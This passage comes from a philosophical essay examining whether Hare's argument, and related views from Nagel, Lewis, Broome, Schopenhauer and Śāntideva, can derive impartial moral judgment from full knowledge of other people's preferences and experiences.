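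It could still apply to a person's own possible futures, but even then the smoker's losses don't clearly show that his present wish is irrational. He might avoid them just by having a friend who won't take the second £5. The same problem arises for beliefs. A man may know that after six drinks he would be sure he could drive safely, but he should not conclude now that he could drive safely after six drinks. Someone can be confident in their own judgment without being confident in the judgment they would have when drunk, addicted or cruel.

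### What the obvious repair would cost

The cases of the sadist and the smoker suggest limiting Conditional Reflection to preferences that a person endorses, or at least does not regard as corrupt. The gentle woman would then not have to adopt the sadist's preference, and the smoker could ignore his later craving. But everyone else could also ignore any preference they disapproved of.

In a 1990 example from Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, which Rønnow-Rasmussen discusses, Socrates has decided to drink the hemlock because he thinks virtue requires it, and his friends want him not to. Socrates knows that in their place he would want the same. But he discounts that preference because he thinks he would have it only through failing to see clearly what virtue requires. Rønnow-Rasmussen replies that Hare does not allow people to appeal to moral convictions at this stage, and that Conditional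 Reflection gives Socrates his friends' preferences whether or not he approves of them. This is correct as an account of Hare, but the reply no longer works once we limit the principle to preferences that a person endorses.

Suppose there is only one friend, that Socrates wants to drink the hemlock with strength 10, and that the friend wants him not to with strength 12. Under Hare's principle, each man ends up with a preference of strength 10 for Socrates drinking it and one of strength 12 against. Under the restricted principle, Socrates has only his own preference, and so does the friend if he thinks Socrates' wish is deluded. The two men may then know everything about each other and still disagree. A Nazi could also dismiss his victims' wish to escape as a preference he does not endorse, and so avoid the argument that Hare designed to defeat him.

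Hare preferred a more neutral restriction, which he took from the philosopher Richard Brandt. It excludes only preferences that would not survive exposure to logic and the facts. Hare thought strange preferences that did survive should count equally because, "however bizarre, they are important to the people who have them". Under this restriction, Socrates could not dismiss his friend's preference just because he disagrees with the values behind it.

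But a sadist may fully understand how much he hurts people and enjoy it more as a result, so his preference could survive too. Rønnow-Rasmussen points out that the same desire might disappear in one person who faced the facts and persist in another. So a preference I would give up now if I faced the facts might survive them if I became a different sort of person. The neutral restriction therefore does not reliably exclude the preferences that caused the trouble, and a restriction that does exclude them relies on the judge's own values.

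Brandt's test also gives an awkward result when people are mistaken. Peter Sandøe describes Danes who refuse to give blood because they fear catching AIDS. They would lose this fear if they understood how donation works, but some of them will never understand it. Someone who considered only their informed preferences would ignore their actual fear and satisfy a wish they do not have.

### Daskal's narrower argument

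In an article published online in 2019, Daskal keeps a restricted version of Hare's argument. He is unsure whether Conditional Reflection holds for preferences, so he applies it to prescriptions. Hare sees no difference, since he thinks prescriptions express preferences. Daskal thinks we can step back from a prescription and assess it, even if we cannot do so with a preference. In his version, I have to adopt what I would be inclined to prescribe in another person's place, provided I consider that prescription "evaluatively informed", which roughly means that it does not rest on a mistake about what matters.

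This still constrains the driver. He presumably sees nothing wrong with wanting one's bicycle left alone, so he cannot ignore the cyclist's objection merely because the bicycle belongs to someone else. But the gentle woman does not have to adopt what she would prescribe if she were a sadist, because she thinks that prescription would rest on bad values.

Daskal's version also helps people who ask for too little. Suppose a woman was raised to think her comfort unimportant, so she hardly minds when her family ignores it. If we gave her preference only its present strength, it would count for very little. Under Daskal's version, people who think she fails to recognize her own worth may have to take on the stronger prescription she would make if she did.

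Daskal uses his argument to support Gibbard and the economist John Harsanyi, who start from what people would agree to if they did not know which positions they would occupy. When someone objects to a rule that puts her at a disadvantage, a defender of the rule can reply, "You'd have agreed". She may ask why an agreement she never made should matter to her. Daskal thinks his argument supports the reply and so makes the reply harder for critics of utilitarianism to dismiss, though he does not claim that the argument alone leads to utilitarianism.

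Daskal's restriction still leaves each person to decide which prescriptions are evaluatively informed. The driver will probably decide sensibly about bicycles, but a fanatic will apply his own values and may conclude that his victims are wrong about what matters. The argument can therefore bring someone with decent values closer to impartiality, but knowing what other people experience does not guarantee decent values.

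### Is suffering different?

A man who would not want anyone to give him heroin if he became an addict would probably not want to be left shaking and sick either. He can want now for somebody to relieve his withdrawal if that happened, preferably by curing the addiction. The gentle woman can also want not to be miserable if she were a sadist without victims, while still wanting nobody to supply her with any. Both reject the desires they would have, but they still don't want to suffer as they would.

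The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "sympathetic *I*" that would limit the principle. On this reading, supposing that I am another person means giving full weight to his preferences about his own experiences, but not to his preferences about his neighbours' diets or sex lives. This is easier to accept than Hare's version, but it is hard to derive from the ordinary meaning of "I", and Hare wanted to derive his theory from the meanings of words.

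Mane Hajdin argued in 1990 that the limit follows from what imagination can do. Suppose a man wants other people not to engage in homosexual acts but will never know whether they do, so his life will feel the same to him either way. If we represent his position by imagining what it is like for him, we gain no reason to prefer either outcome. Rønnow-Rasmussen replies that Hare's principle covers all preferences, including ones whose frustration nobody feels. He seems right about Hare's theory, but Hajdin's example shows that Hare cannot support the whole principle by appealing to what other people's experiences are like.

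Limiting the principle to experiences would also weaken other parts of Hare's theory. Gibbard argued that if moral thinking gives weight to preferences about things other than one's own experiences, two rational and fully informed people may still disagree. Hare could exclude these preferences, but then he could no longer answer the fanatic by weighing the fanatic's ideal as one preference among others. His theory would also give people a weaker reason to keep promises to someone who has since died.

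Even for suffering, the onlooker's aversion probably need not be as strong as the sufferer's. A prisoner under torture may want the pain to stop so badly that he would betray his friends. A former prisoner who remembers this well may dread it and still want now to hold out if it happened again. Hare could say that the former prisoner's aversion is as strong as the tortured prisoner's but his loyalty is stronger. But torture has weakened the tortured prisoner's loyalty relative to his wish for relief, and under Conditional Reflection the former prisoner should take on that weaker loyalty too.

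A driver might fully understand how annoyed the cyclist would be, yet acquire only a weaker aversion to being annoyed in the cyclist's place. He would then have discounted the cyclist's annoyance before weighing it against his own wish to park. If the cyclist never noticed, there would be no annoyance for the driver to weigh.

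## How could preferences about many imagined positions yield one impartial verdict?

If Hare is right about step A, someone who has imagined himself in several positions has several preferences, one for each position. He still has to get from these preferences to a single judgment about what to do, and according to step C, that judgment must give them equal weight.

Rabinowicz tests this step with an example in which a teacher has agreed to meet two students, John and Mary, without fixing a time. He is still at home when he learns that both are already waiting. He prefers cycling to driving with a strength of 4. The students want him there as soon as possible, so they prefer that he drive, John with a strength of 3 and Mary with a strength of 2. A preference utilitarian adds these up, gets 4 − 3 − 2 = −1 for cycling, and concludes that he should drive.

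The students' wishes aren't corrupt, so the objections about sadists and smokers do not arise here. By Conditional Reflection, the teacher has a preference of +4 about cycling in the actual situation, −3 about cycling in the situation where he is John, and −2 about cycling in the one where he is Mary, or (+4, −3, −2) for short. Hare thought the teacher could balance these preferences as he would balance his own wish for fresh air against his wish to save time.

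### Three preferences about three situations

G. F. Schueler in 1984 and Ingmar Persson in 1989 pointed out a gap in this reasoning. A wish for fresh air and a wish to save time conflict because both are about this morning's journey, but the teacher's three preferences are about three different situations. If he cycles, he satisfies his preference about the actual situation without frustrating his preferences about being John or Mary, because he is neither. Similarly, a woman who wants an umbrella if it rains and sunglasses if it is sunny does not have to decide which she wants more.

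Rabinowicz calls this the No-Conflict Problem, and it arises however strong the acquired preferences are. If John and Mary were desperate, and the teacher's preferences about their positions were −300 and −200, his cycling would still frustrate neither preference. Zeno Vendler tried to dissolve the problem by denying that the imagined situations are distinct from the actual one. The other proposals accept the distinction and look for a way to combine the preferences.

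### Extending one preference at a time

Hare himself brought these preferences together through universalizability, as in the parking case. If the teacher judges that he ought to cycle, his +4 preference also applies to John's position, for which he already has a −3 preference. Elstein (2013), in *Prescriptions and Universalizability*, therefore thinks that Schueler misread Hare. The two preferences Hare compares are both about the imagined situation, so they do conflict.

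This method gives the utilitarian answer when only two people are involved, as in the parking case, but Persson noticed that it gives the wrong answer when both students are waiting. The teacher extends his +4 preference to John's position, where only John's −3 opposes it, and to Mary's, where only her −2 does. His preference is stronger each time, so he cycles, even though the students' preferences together outweigh his. He would also cycle if a thousand students were waiting, each with an aversion of 3, because he weighs his preference against only one student's at a time.

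Elstein describes another odd result. Suppose the teacher and a colleague each want something done with a strength of 4, and a third person opposes it with a strength of 5. The total is +3, so a utilitarian would do it. When the teacher imagines being the opponent, the opponent's 5 outweighs his own 4, so he cannot judge that he ought to do it. When he imagines being the colleague, both preferences he compares favour the action, so he cannot judge that he ought not to do it either, and the action comes out as morally optional.

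Extending one preference at a time is unbiased. A preference of strength 4 beats one of strength 3 no matter who has which, and the teacher would have to accept the same result if he were one of the students. But the method never adds preferences together, so an agent could follow it and be impartial without being a utilitarian.

### Pretending not to know which position is one's own

Persson suggested filling the gap with a veil of ignorance, a device that Rawls made famous and Harsanyi had used in 1953. After acquiring his three preferences, the teacher pretends not to know whether he is himself, John or Mary. He treats the three possibilities as equally likely and chooses the action with the best expected result. Cycling scores 4/3 − 3/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so he drives. The expected result is the average of the preferences, so this method always picks the same action as the utilitarian would.

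Persson himself thought that the veil did not belong in Hare's theory. Hare wanted people to reason from all the relevant facts, but the veil requires the teacher to set aside one of them, his own identity. Rabinowicz sums up the difficulty as "pretence in, pretence out". If the teacher only pretends to accept the premises, he has no reason to accept the conclusion. Harsanyi thought such a pretence suitable for an ideal observer, but a man deciding how to get to work can hardly persuade himself that he might be one of the people waiting for him. In his reply to Persson, Hare rejected the veil and offered a different repair, which neither Rabinowicz nor Elstein finds satisfactory.

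The veil removes knowledge, so it is especially awkward for anyone who hopes that knowledge will make people impartial. A teacher who used everything he knew would assign a probability of 1 to being in his own position and 0 to being in any other, so he would cycle.

The equal probabilities are also an assumption. If the teacher pretended that he had a one-half chance of being himself and a one-quarter chance of being each student, cycling would score 2 − 0.75 − 0.5 = +0.75. He could not learn that he should assign each person a one-third chance just by learning more about John and Mary.

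### Changing one's preferences as little as possible

In 1996 Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg proposed a method that involves no pretence. To make a moral judgment, the teacher needs the same preference about all three situations, written (x, x, x). He starts with (+4, −3, −2), so he has to change some of his preferences. Philosophers who study belief revision usually hold that we should change our beliefs no more than new information requires. Rabinowicz and Strömberg apply the same principle to preferences, so the teacher should move to the uniform set nearest to the one he has.

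Each set of three numbers is a point in three-dimensional space, with one dimension for each position. If the teacher measures distance in the ordinary Euclidean way, he has to find the x that minimizes

(x − 4)² + (x + 3)² + (x + 2)² = 3x² + 2x + 29.

The answer is x = −1/3, so he drives. This is the average of his three preferences, and Rabinowicz and Strömberg proved that the Euclidean method always gives the average. The method also works with more than two options. If the teacher could also take a bus, he would average the preferences about each option and choose the one with the highest average.

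Another measure, city-block distance, adds up the differences without squaring them, like the distance someone walks on a grid of streets. The x that minimizes it is the median, the middle number when the preferences are in order. For (+4, −3, −2) the median is −2, so the teacher still drives.

Now suppose he wants to cycle with a strength of 6 and each student is against it with a strength of only 1. The average of (+6, −1, −1) is +4/3, so under Euclidean distance he cycles, as a utilitarian would. The median is −1, so under city-block distance he drives, and he would still drive if his 6 were 600. With an odd number of people, none of them indifferent, the majority always gets its way under city-block distance, however little it cares. When two people disagree, there may be no verdict. If their preferences are +3 and −2, every x from −2 to +3 has the same total distance from them.

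One could also count only the largest difference, which gives the midpoint between the two most extreme preferences. The table compares the three measures, and its last row is Rabinowicz's own example.

| Preferences about cycling | Euclidean (average) | City-block (median) | Largest difference only (midpoint) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+4, −3, −2) | −1/3, drive | −2, drive | +1/2, cycle |
| (+6, −1, −1) | +4/3, cycle | −1, drive | +5/2, cycle |
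| (+6, 0, −3) | +1, cycle | 0, indifferent | +3/2, cycle |

All three measures are impartial, in the sense that the result stays the same if any two people swap preferences. Only Euclidean distance always gives the utilitarian result, so Hare's defenders need a reason to prefer it. Rabinowicz is puzzled that this measure fits utilitarianism, and writes, "I wish I knew the answer". Squaring the differences makes one large departure from somebody's preference worse than several small ones that add up to the same amount. That looks like a concern for fairness, yet utilitarians care only about the total and not about how it is distributed.

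Elstein is not sure that squaring has anything to do with fairness. He suggests that we already settle conflicts among our own preferences by averaging, since we let a very strong wish count in proportion to its strength, and that we could extend this habit to other people's preferences. This is a reasonable suggestion, but our ordinary conflicts are between preferences about a single situation. The No-Conflict Problem gave us reason to doubt that we should treat preferences about imagined positions in the same way.

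The teacher could also measure distance in a way that favours himself. Suppose he counts the squared change in his preference about the actual situation ten times as heavily as the other changes. The nearest uniform preference is then (40 − 3 − 2)/12, or about +2.9, so he cycles. Any weight above 1.25 would change the verdict. Rabinowicz and Strömberg exclude such measures because favouring the actual situation would go against the spirit of universalizability. They may be right, but they are requiring impartiality from the start, and the teacher could know everything about his students without accepting that requirement.

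It is also unclear why people should change their preferences as little as possible. People have a reason not to give up beliefs needlessly, because they take those beliefs to be true. Rabinowicz admits that no similar reason applies to preferences unless they are really beliefs about what is valuable, which he doubts. He suggests that large changes may be harder to make than small ones. That might give the teacher a good reason to save effort, but it is an odd basis for telling him what he morally ought to do.

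### Extending every preference at once

Elstein's own proposal, which he first made privately to Rabinowicz, stays closer to Hare. The teacher extends all three preferences at once instead of testing them one by one, so the +4, −3 and −2 each apply to all three situations. In each situation he now has three preferences about the same journey, and these do conflict. He balances them in the ordinary way, gets 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, and drives. If a thousand students were waiting, all their preferences would count together. Rabinowicz thinks this may well be the best way to fill the gap.

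For a while, the teacher has to accept both that he ought to cycle and that he ought not to. He can accept both judgments if each is only *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts for or against cycling but other considerations can outweigh it. Cycling is right insofar as he wants to do it, and wrong insofar as he would mind if he were John. Hare recognized moral judgments that can give way to others, but he saw them as simple rules with exceptions. Rabinowicz knows of no place where Hare considers judgments that keep their force even when others outweigh them.

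It is harder to explain why the teacher should extend each preference separately. Universalizability applies to moral judgments, and his aversion to waiting if he were John is only a preference about that situation. He wants to reach a universal verdict, but a verdict can be universal even if the preferences it is based on are not. Rabinowicz says he does not know how to deal with this problem.

Elstein answers that when the teacher lets a preference count towards a moral verdict, he treats it as a moral reason. A moral reason in one situation must also be a reason in every situation with the same general features. So if the teacher thinks the aversion he would have as John is a moral reason against cycling in that imagined situation, he must also accept John's aversion as a reason against cycling in the actual situation.

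This is a good answer for someone who already counts every preference as a moral reason and weighs it by its strength, but Nagel's libertarian, for example, does not do this.

Other people may agree that every preference is a reason but weigh the reasons differently. Gale argues in *Hare's Error* that universalizability requires us only to treat like cases alike, so we may give one party's interests extra weight as long as we do so in every similar case. For example, the teacher might hold that the preferences of whoever has to make the journey count double. Cycling then scores 8 − 3 − 2 = +3. This principle doesn't refer to any particular person, and he can apply it equally well to the situation in which he is John and somebody else is cycling. Gale's own example is Rawls's maximin principle, which takes everyone's preferences into account but gives priority to those of the worst off.

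Hare could reply that the teacher won't accept the double-weight principle once he imagines being John and having to wait. He would certainly dislike the principle in John's position, but he likes it in his own. To decide whether the dislike should prevail, he needs to know how much weight to give each position, which the principle was supposed to determine.

Two teachers could know exactly the same things about their students, both acquire the preferences (+4, −3, −2), and still choose differently. One adds up the numbers and drives, while the other counts the traveller double and cycles. If Conditional Reflection is true, knowledge gives each of them the three numbers but doesn't determine how to combine them. In Elstein's version, equal weight comes from applying universalizability to each preference separately and then balancing the preferences by strength alone. In Rabinowicz and Strömberg's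 version, it comes from the measure of distance.

### Whose units?

These numbers rely on Hare's assumption of a common scale for the strength of different people's preferences. If John's 3 were worth only 1.5 on the teacher's scale, cycling would score 4 − 1.5 − 2 = +0.5 and the verdict would change.

Economists have a standard way to measure the strength of one person's preferences. Suppose Mary is indifferent between a guaranteed cinema ticket and a coin toss that gives her a concert ticket if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The concert is then worth twice as much to her as the film, compared with getting nothing. But this method doesn't show whether the concert is worth more to Mary than to John. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) attributes this difficulty to each person having a separate ranking of how things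 might go, with no obvious connection between one person's ranking and another's.

Yet people make such comparisons all the time. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, imagines having a ticket to a Mozart concert that he can't attend and wondering which friend would enjoy it most. He points out that a utilitarian needs to compare only gains and losses. The teacher doesn't have to know whether John is the happier of the two, only whether John would lose more by waiting than the teacher would by driving. Greaves and Lederman also think it implausible to deny all such comparisons. If a man gives five dollars and a child in a malarial region gets a mosquito net as a result, the man's loss is surely smaller than the child's expected gain.

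Conditional Reflection presupposes a common scale, so it can't provide one. The teacher can compare his copy of John's preference with his other preferences, because they are all in his own mind. But under this principle the copy must be as strong as John's original, which makes sense only if there is already a scale for comparing the strength of John's preference with the strength of the teacher's.

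### Would people who knew the causes of taste rank lives alike?

Harsanyi thought that knowledge of psychology could provide the scale. People have different tastes because they differ in their genes, education and experience. Harsanyi uses R for all the characteristics that explain a person's tastes, and A for the resources available to that person. Psychological laws then determine how much satisfaction, V(A, R), the person gets. Since R includes everything that makes one person's tastes differ from another's, V is the same for everybody. Anyone who knew V could work out how much John minds waiting and how much the teacher enjoys cycling, and could compare the two.

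Harsanyi admits we know very little about these laws, so we have to rely on rough estimates of V and will make mistakes, especially about people from very different cultures. He gives the example of people who say they get great pleasure from an esoteric kind of abstract art that he doesn't enjoy. He may have no way to tell whether they really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves.

From this idea, Harsanyi and the economist Kenneth Arrow drew the stronger conclusion that everybody should rank whole lives in the same way, once we include everything that causes people's tastes to differ. Economists call preferences about whole lives, including the tastes and character that go with them, extended preferences. For example, someone might prefer life as the teacher, loving fresh air and riding a bicycle, to life as John, impatient and in a corridor. If Harsanyi and Arrow are right, fully informed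 people would share a single scale on which to compare the teacher's preferences with his students'.

Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, argues that this confuses what makes us have a preference with what the preference is about. He imagines someone whose taste for comfort over excitement grows with age. If c is the amount of comfort in her life, e the amount of excitement and t her age, this formula could represent her preferences:

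U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e

Her age is a cause of her preferences, and U represents only her preferences about comfort and excitement, so we can't use it to tell whether she would rather be 40 or 60. Suppose she has 100 units of comfort and 10 of excitement. Using logarithms to base 10, U is 1.4 when she is 40 and 1.6 when she is 60. If we multiply the formula by 100/t, it still ranks every combination of comfort and excitement in the same order at any given age, so it represents her preferences just as well. But the new formula gives 3.5 at 40 and about 2.7 at 60, so the higher value is now at the younger age.

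Broome thinks Harsanyi made a more complicated version of this mistake. A single formula may well predict anyone's preferences about whole lives from the causes that act on that person. But it contains a different ranking of lives for each set of causes, and it doesn't show which ranking is right or combine them into one that everybody shares.

Broome illustrates this with his own preferences. He would rather be an academic, even with a British academic's pay and conditions, than a financial adviser with an adviser's income and character. He values knowledge, and an academic has a slight chance of adding to it. He knows that if he were a financial adviser he would not value knowledge as he does now, and he expects that a real financial adviser would prefer her own life to his. Each can understand what caused the other's values and still judge both lives by their own values.

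Hare might say that Conditional Reflection requires Broome to take on the adviser's preferences. But that would give Broome only a preference about the case in which he is the adviser. He would keep his present preference about the case in which he is an academic, and he would still need a way to compare the two.

Broome finds another argument in Harsanyi's work. If I had all of John's characteristics, nothing of my own personality would be left. So living John's life with all his characteristics would be exactly as good for me as it is for John, and the same must be true for anyone else who imagines living it. If people always prefer the life that would be better for them, they must all rank lives the same way.

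Broome accepts all of this except the last step. He considers two reasons for thinking that people prefer what is better for them. One is that getting what we prefer is what makes our lives go well. But my preferring John's life to Mary's can hardly make John better off than Mary. The other is that rational and well-informed people will prefer whatever is better. Broome replies that he and the financial adviser may both be rational and well informed and still value knowledge and luxury differently. He doubts there is any fact about which of their lives is better. He is sure we can compare how well off different people are, but he thinks such comparisons have to rest on something other than preferences.

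Greaves and Lederman think that extended preferences make better sense than some critics allow, but they too deny that everyone has the same extended preferences, at least if being fully informed and rational does not include having the right values. If they and Broome are right, the teacher and John could know everything about each other, give every position equal weight, and still disagree about whether the teacher should drive, because they would value a sunny bicycle ride differently compared with a shorter wait. Greaves and Lederman point out that anyone who uses extended preferences to compare people's well-being must then find a way to combine many different rankings into one.

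## Would an agent that knew every perspective still favour its own?

The teacher in the last example had three preferences, each about a different situation, so he could cycle to work without frustrating any of them (the No-Conflict Problem). Zeno Vendler argued in 1988 that there was only one situation. When the teacher imagines being John, he pictures an impatient student in a corridor, with John's body, memories and wishes, waiting for a teacher who is still at home. This is the actual situation, imagined from John's perspective. In a passage that Rabinowicz quotes, Vendler writes, "I do not touch the world: I merely switch perspectives on it."

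Vendler relies on David Hume's observation that we never experience an "I". He concludes that the "I" is only an empty frame, which could hold anyone's experiences. *How to be somebody else* makes a similar point about imagining being the ballerina Darcey Bussell. If I imagine her body, her character and even what her experiences are like, what do I add by supposing that she is me? If I add nothing, then the wish the teacher has when he imagines being John and his wish to cycle are both about this morning's journey, so they conflict and he can weigh them.

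### Whose interests does self-concern protect?

Rabinowicz finds Vendler's view very attractive but thinks it damages Hare's argument elsewhere. Conditional Reflection depends on self-concern. I now want a doctor to set my leg if I ever break it, because I would be the one in pain. But if Vendler is right, the teacher who imagines being John imagines nothing happening to the teacher. Only the empty frame has moved, and the teacher's self-concern is for a particular person, so it gives him no reason to take on John's wish. If the teacher instead imagines himself in John's place, self-concern applies, but the imagined situation differs from the actual one, and the No-Conflict Problem returns.

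The Polish philosopher Krzysztof Saja replied that self-concern extends as far as the word "I" does, because on Hare's account concern is part of the word's meaning. Rabinowicz (2010), in *Odwracanie ról* ("Role Reversals"), agrees that this was Hare's view but finds it too easy to be true. He can imagine having a different job, wife or character, and he can sensibly carry a mobile phone in case he breaks a leg, but in all these cases he is still Wlodek Rabinowicz. He thinks people associate "I" with concern because the word normally refers to the person they are, but they can resist the association. A thief might think that if he were Jones, he would be very upset by the theft, but that this doesn't bother him because he doesn't care about Jones.

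Saja would say that the thief knows only what Jones would feel, and has not imagined feeling it himself as Jones. Rabinowicz doubts that anyone can enter into another person's feelings without imagining himself in that person's place, but he is not sure whether he or Saja is right. The thief's thought is easy to understand and does not sound contradictory, which counts in Rabinowicz's favour.

### Knowing everything except who you are

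In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack. The trail grew thicker with each lap, until he realized that he was the shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped following the trail only when he believed "I am making a mess". Believing "John Perry is making a mess" would not explain why he stopped unless he also believed that he was John Perry. Perry calls "I" an essential indexical because replacing it with a name or description removes the explanation of what he did.

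Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is, perhaps because each sees every part of the world equally well. If one of them found out, he would know more than before, even though he already knew every fact about the world.

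Suppose that each god also knows what both lives are like and cares only about himself. A storm is coming that will make the god on the tallest mountain suffer with a strength of 4 and the god on the coldest with a strength of 6. One of the gods can shield either mountain, but not both. If he thinks he is equally likely to be either god, his expected suffering is 2 if he leaves the tallest mountain exposed and 3 if he leaves the coldest exposed. He therefore shields the coldest, as an impartial agent would. When he learns that he lives on the tallest mountain, he shields that one instead, so he was impartial only because he did not know which god he was.

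Lewis applies the same idea to desires. His gods like their world exactly as it is, and neither cares which god he is. If one of them wanted to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would have an additional desire, but it would not be a desire about what the world is like. An egoist's special concern for himself can be a desire of this kind, so he can have it without being wrong about anyone else's experiences. Lewis compares knowledge of the world to a portable map with no dot showing where the map is. The map is incomplete but not misleading. An egoist can accept everything on it and still care most about what happens where he is.

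Some philosophers reject the idea that there are essential indexicals. *Some Comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* quotes Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2013), who wrote that "the entire topic is an illusion", but sides with Perry. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) maintains that there are some. The egoist does not need to settle this dispute, because John Perry could want things to go better for John Perry than for other people.

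Thomas (2026), in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest*, argues that finding out who you are gives you no reason to favour yourself. He imagines an impersonal observer who controls everybody's actions and knows every experience, including each person's sense of being himself. This observer has no reason to favour person A over person B. If it then jumps at random into A's mind and thinks "I am A", Thomas says it learns nothing, because it already knew that A feels like A. He concludes that people who favour themselves treat other people's experiences as less real than their own.

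Thomas is right that an agent can know which body it controls without favouring that person. Perry might have tidied up the sugar only for the other shoppers' sake. But Lewis's gods seem to lack some knowledge even if they know what each god's sense of self is like. Thomas also stresses that his observer treats people alike only because it has no reason to treat them differently, not because it has a reason to promote everyone's interests. It would be just as neutral if it let both A and B burn. A real person already cares about himself, and may still do so after being told that "I am A" adds no information.

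### Nagel's argument from equally real people

Thomas is trying to revive an argument from Thomas Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). Korsgaard (1993), in *The Reasons We Can Share*, explains it with the case of someone who is tormenting a stranger. Asked how he would like it if a stranger did that to him, he should see that he would resent it as well as dislike it, because he would think that his dislike gave the stranger a reason to stop. But to the stranger he is just another person. So he must think that any person's dislike of torment, including his victim's, gives everyone a reason to stop it. Nagel thought that anyone who denied this would be failing to see himself as one person among others who are equally real.

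An egoist can accept that everybody is equally real and still hold that each person has reasons to look after only himself. In Arnold Zuboff's *Why Should I Care About Morality?*, Gyges can get £10 by pushing a button that kills a remote stranger. He admits that he would hate somebody to do this to him, but points out that in this case the stranger would die and he would get the money. He could also say that a stranger who pushed the button on him would be dangerous but would not be overlooking any reason.

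Thomas describes a different problem with Nagel's argument, which Nicholas Sturgeon found in 1974. Suppose a baseball player believes that the runner on first base has a reason to try to steal second. This belief can move him to run if he also knows that he is the runner. But Nagel's impersonal standpoint excludes knowledge of who one is, so no belief held from that standpoint could move anyone to act. So if someone's self-interested reasons don't move him when he describes them impersonally, that isn't a sign that he doubts other people are real.

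Nagel later gave up much of the argument. In a postscript that Korsgaard quotes, he says it shows that every personal reason has a counterpart that applies to everyone, but that the personal reason may "retain some independent force". Suppose the driver's wish to park gives everyone, including him, a reason of strength 4, and the cyclist's wish gives everyone a reason of strength 6. If the driver's personal reason adds another 4, his reasons for parking total 8 against the cyclist's 6, so he moves the bicycle. By *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel no longer thought that every personal reason had such a counterpart. A man who wants to climb Kilimanjaro may have a good reason to do so without anyone else having a reason to help him. Powell concludes in *Revisiting Nagel on Altruism* that Nagel's original argument fails, as must any argument of its kind.

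Nagel still held that pain gives everyone a reason to want it to stop. He imagines a burn patient asking why his neighbour's pain gives him any reason to want the neighbour to have a painkiller. Nagel finds the question crazy, because the neighbour's pain is just as awful as the patient's own. But he accepts that someone could deny the patient has such a reason without contradicting himself. Nagel's claim is about value, and a person could know exactly how burns feel without accepting it.

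Nagel does not ask people to give up the boundary between themselves and others. Still, someone who sees themselves as one person among billions might conclude that nobody matters, including themselves. Nagel replies that even from a detached standpoint we should take into account how much things matter to the people involved. This is reasonable, but someone could find that nothing matters from that standpoint without overlooking anybody's experience.

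### Schopenhauer on compassion

Arthur Schopenhauer argued in *On the Basis of Morality* (1840) that people are not ultimately separate. Following Kant, he held that space and time belong only to the way things appear to us. He thought that separate things could exist only in space and time, so the reality behind appearances, which he called the will, cannot be many. In his view, an egoist sees himself as completely separate from everyone else, while a compassionate person recognizes himself in others, even if he cannot explain why.

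Schopenhauer held that when we feel compassion, we remain aware throughout that the other person is the one suffering. He was objecting to the Italian philosopher Ubaldo Cassina, who had proposed that compassion means mistaking another person's pain for one's own. Schopenhauer also thought that instruction could teach a selfish man better ways to get what he wants but could not make him compassionate. On this view, a driver could learn everything about the cyclist's annoyance and still see him as a stranger.

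Even if Schopenhauer is right that reality is one, it isn't clear why that gives us a reason to be kind. He calls this reality the will and describes it as a blind striving that feeds on itself, so it isn't a person with a welfare to protect. If we discovered that a torturer and his victim are the same will, we might despair instead of becoming kinder.

In *The World as Will and Representation*, Schopenhauer says that full insight ends in resignation. Someone who partly sees through the separation between individuals may be very kind. The saint, who sees through it completely, takes on the suffering of the whole world, then turns away from life, stops wanting things and is no longer concerned even for himself.

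### Śāntideva on suffering without an owner

Śāntideva, a Buddhist monk who lived in India in about the eighth century, also argued that the boundary between selves is unreal. In the *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, a guide to living for the benefit of all beings, he considers someone who ignores other people's pain because it doesn't hurt him. This person's own future pain doesn't hurt him now either, yet he takes precautions against it. He also uses his hand to take a thorn out of his foot, although the foot's pain is not the hand's. If he says that he will be the one who feels the future pain, Śāntideva replies that this is a mistake, because a person is a series of states, and a series is no more a thing in its own right than a queue is. Śāntideva concludes that suffering has no owner and that we should remove it simply because it is suffering.

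This is a serious challenge to an egoist who plans for his old age because he thinks a lasting self will be there to enjoy it. But he could respond by caring less about his future instead of more about other people. People already care about where they are in their own lives. Lewis describes looking forward to sitting by the fire after he has finished the year's graduate admissions and thinking "Thank goodness that's over!" He already knows when the work will end, so his relief will come from being past it. Someone persuaded by Śāntideva might decide that only his present experience mattered to him.

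Śāntideva considers why we should remove suffering at all. He answers that nobody disputes that we should, and that if we should remove any suffering, we should remove all of it. If we need not remove all of it, he adds, we need not remove our own. Paul Williams, a scholar of Buddhism, objected in 1998 that the argument undermines compassion, because pain is bad only for somebody. A defender of Śāntideva can reply that pain hurts whether or not a lasting self owns it. But a cat has no theory of the self, and it still tries to get a thorn out of its own paw while ignoring one in another cat's paw. People who gave up belief in a self might still not be moved by others' pain as they are by their own. In addition to his argument, Śāntideva recommended a long training in meditation on exchanging oneself with others.

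### If there is only one subject

Zuboff and the philosopher Daniel Kolak have argued that there is only one subject, who has everyone's experiences. According to Zuboff, an experience is mine because it has a certain immediacy, and every experience has that immediacy for whoever has it. He concludes that all experiences are mine, although separate brains prevent me from remembering them together. If so, Gyges would be accepting £10 to kill himself in another body. David Pearce similarly calls egocentrism a delusion.

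One of Zuboff's arguments is about probability. On the ordinary view, I exist only because particular sperm and eggs met in every generation of my ancestors, which was extremely unlikely. If every conscious being is me, my existence was almost certain. A critic can reply that somebody wins every lottery, and that anyone who happened to be born could be equally surprised. Gyges could not work out whether Zuboff or the critic was right by learning exactly how the stranger would feel.

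If there were only one subject, prudence could lead to impartiality. A driver who gained 4 by moving the bicycle would also lose 6 as the cyclist, so he would leave it alone. Hare similarly suggested, in his 1989 reply to Persson, imagining that one person occupies all the roles in turn. Where the roles were too different for this, that person could experience them as vivid dreams or hallucinations. Rabinowicz objects that a man who dreams he is in prison may long to be free, but once awake he needn't care as much about what happens in the dream.

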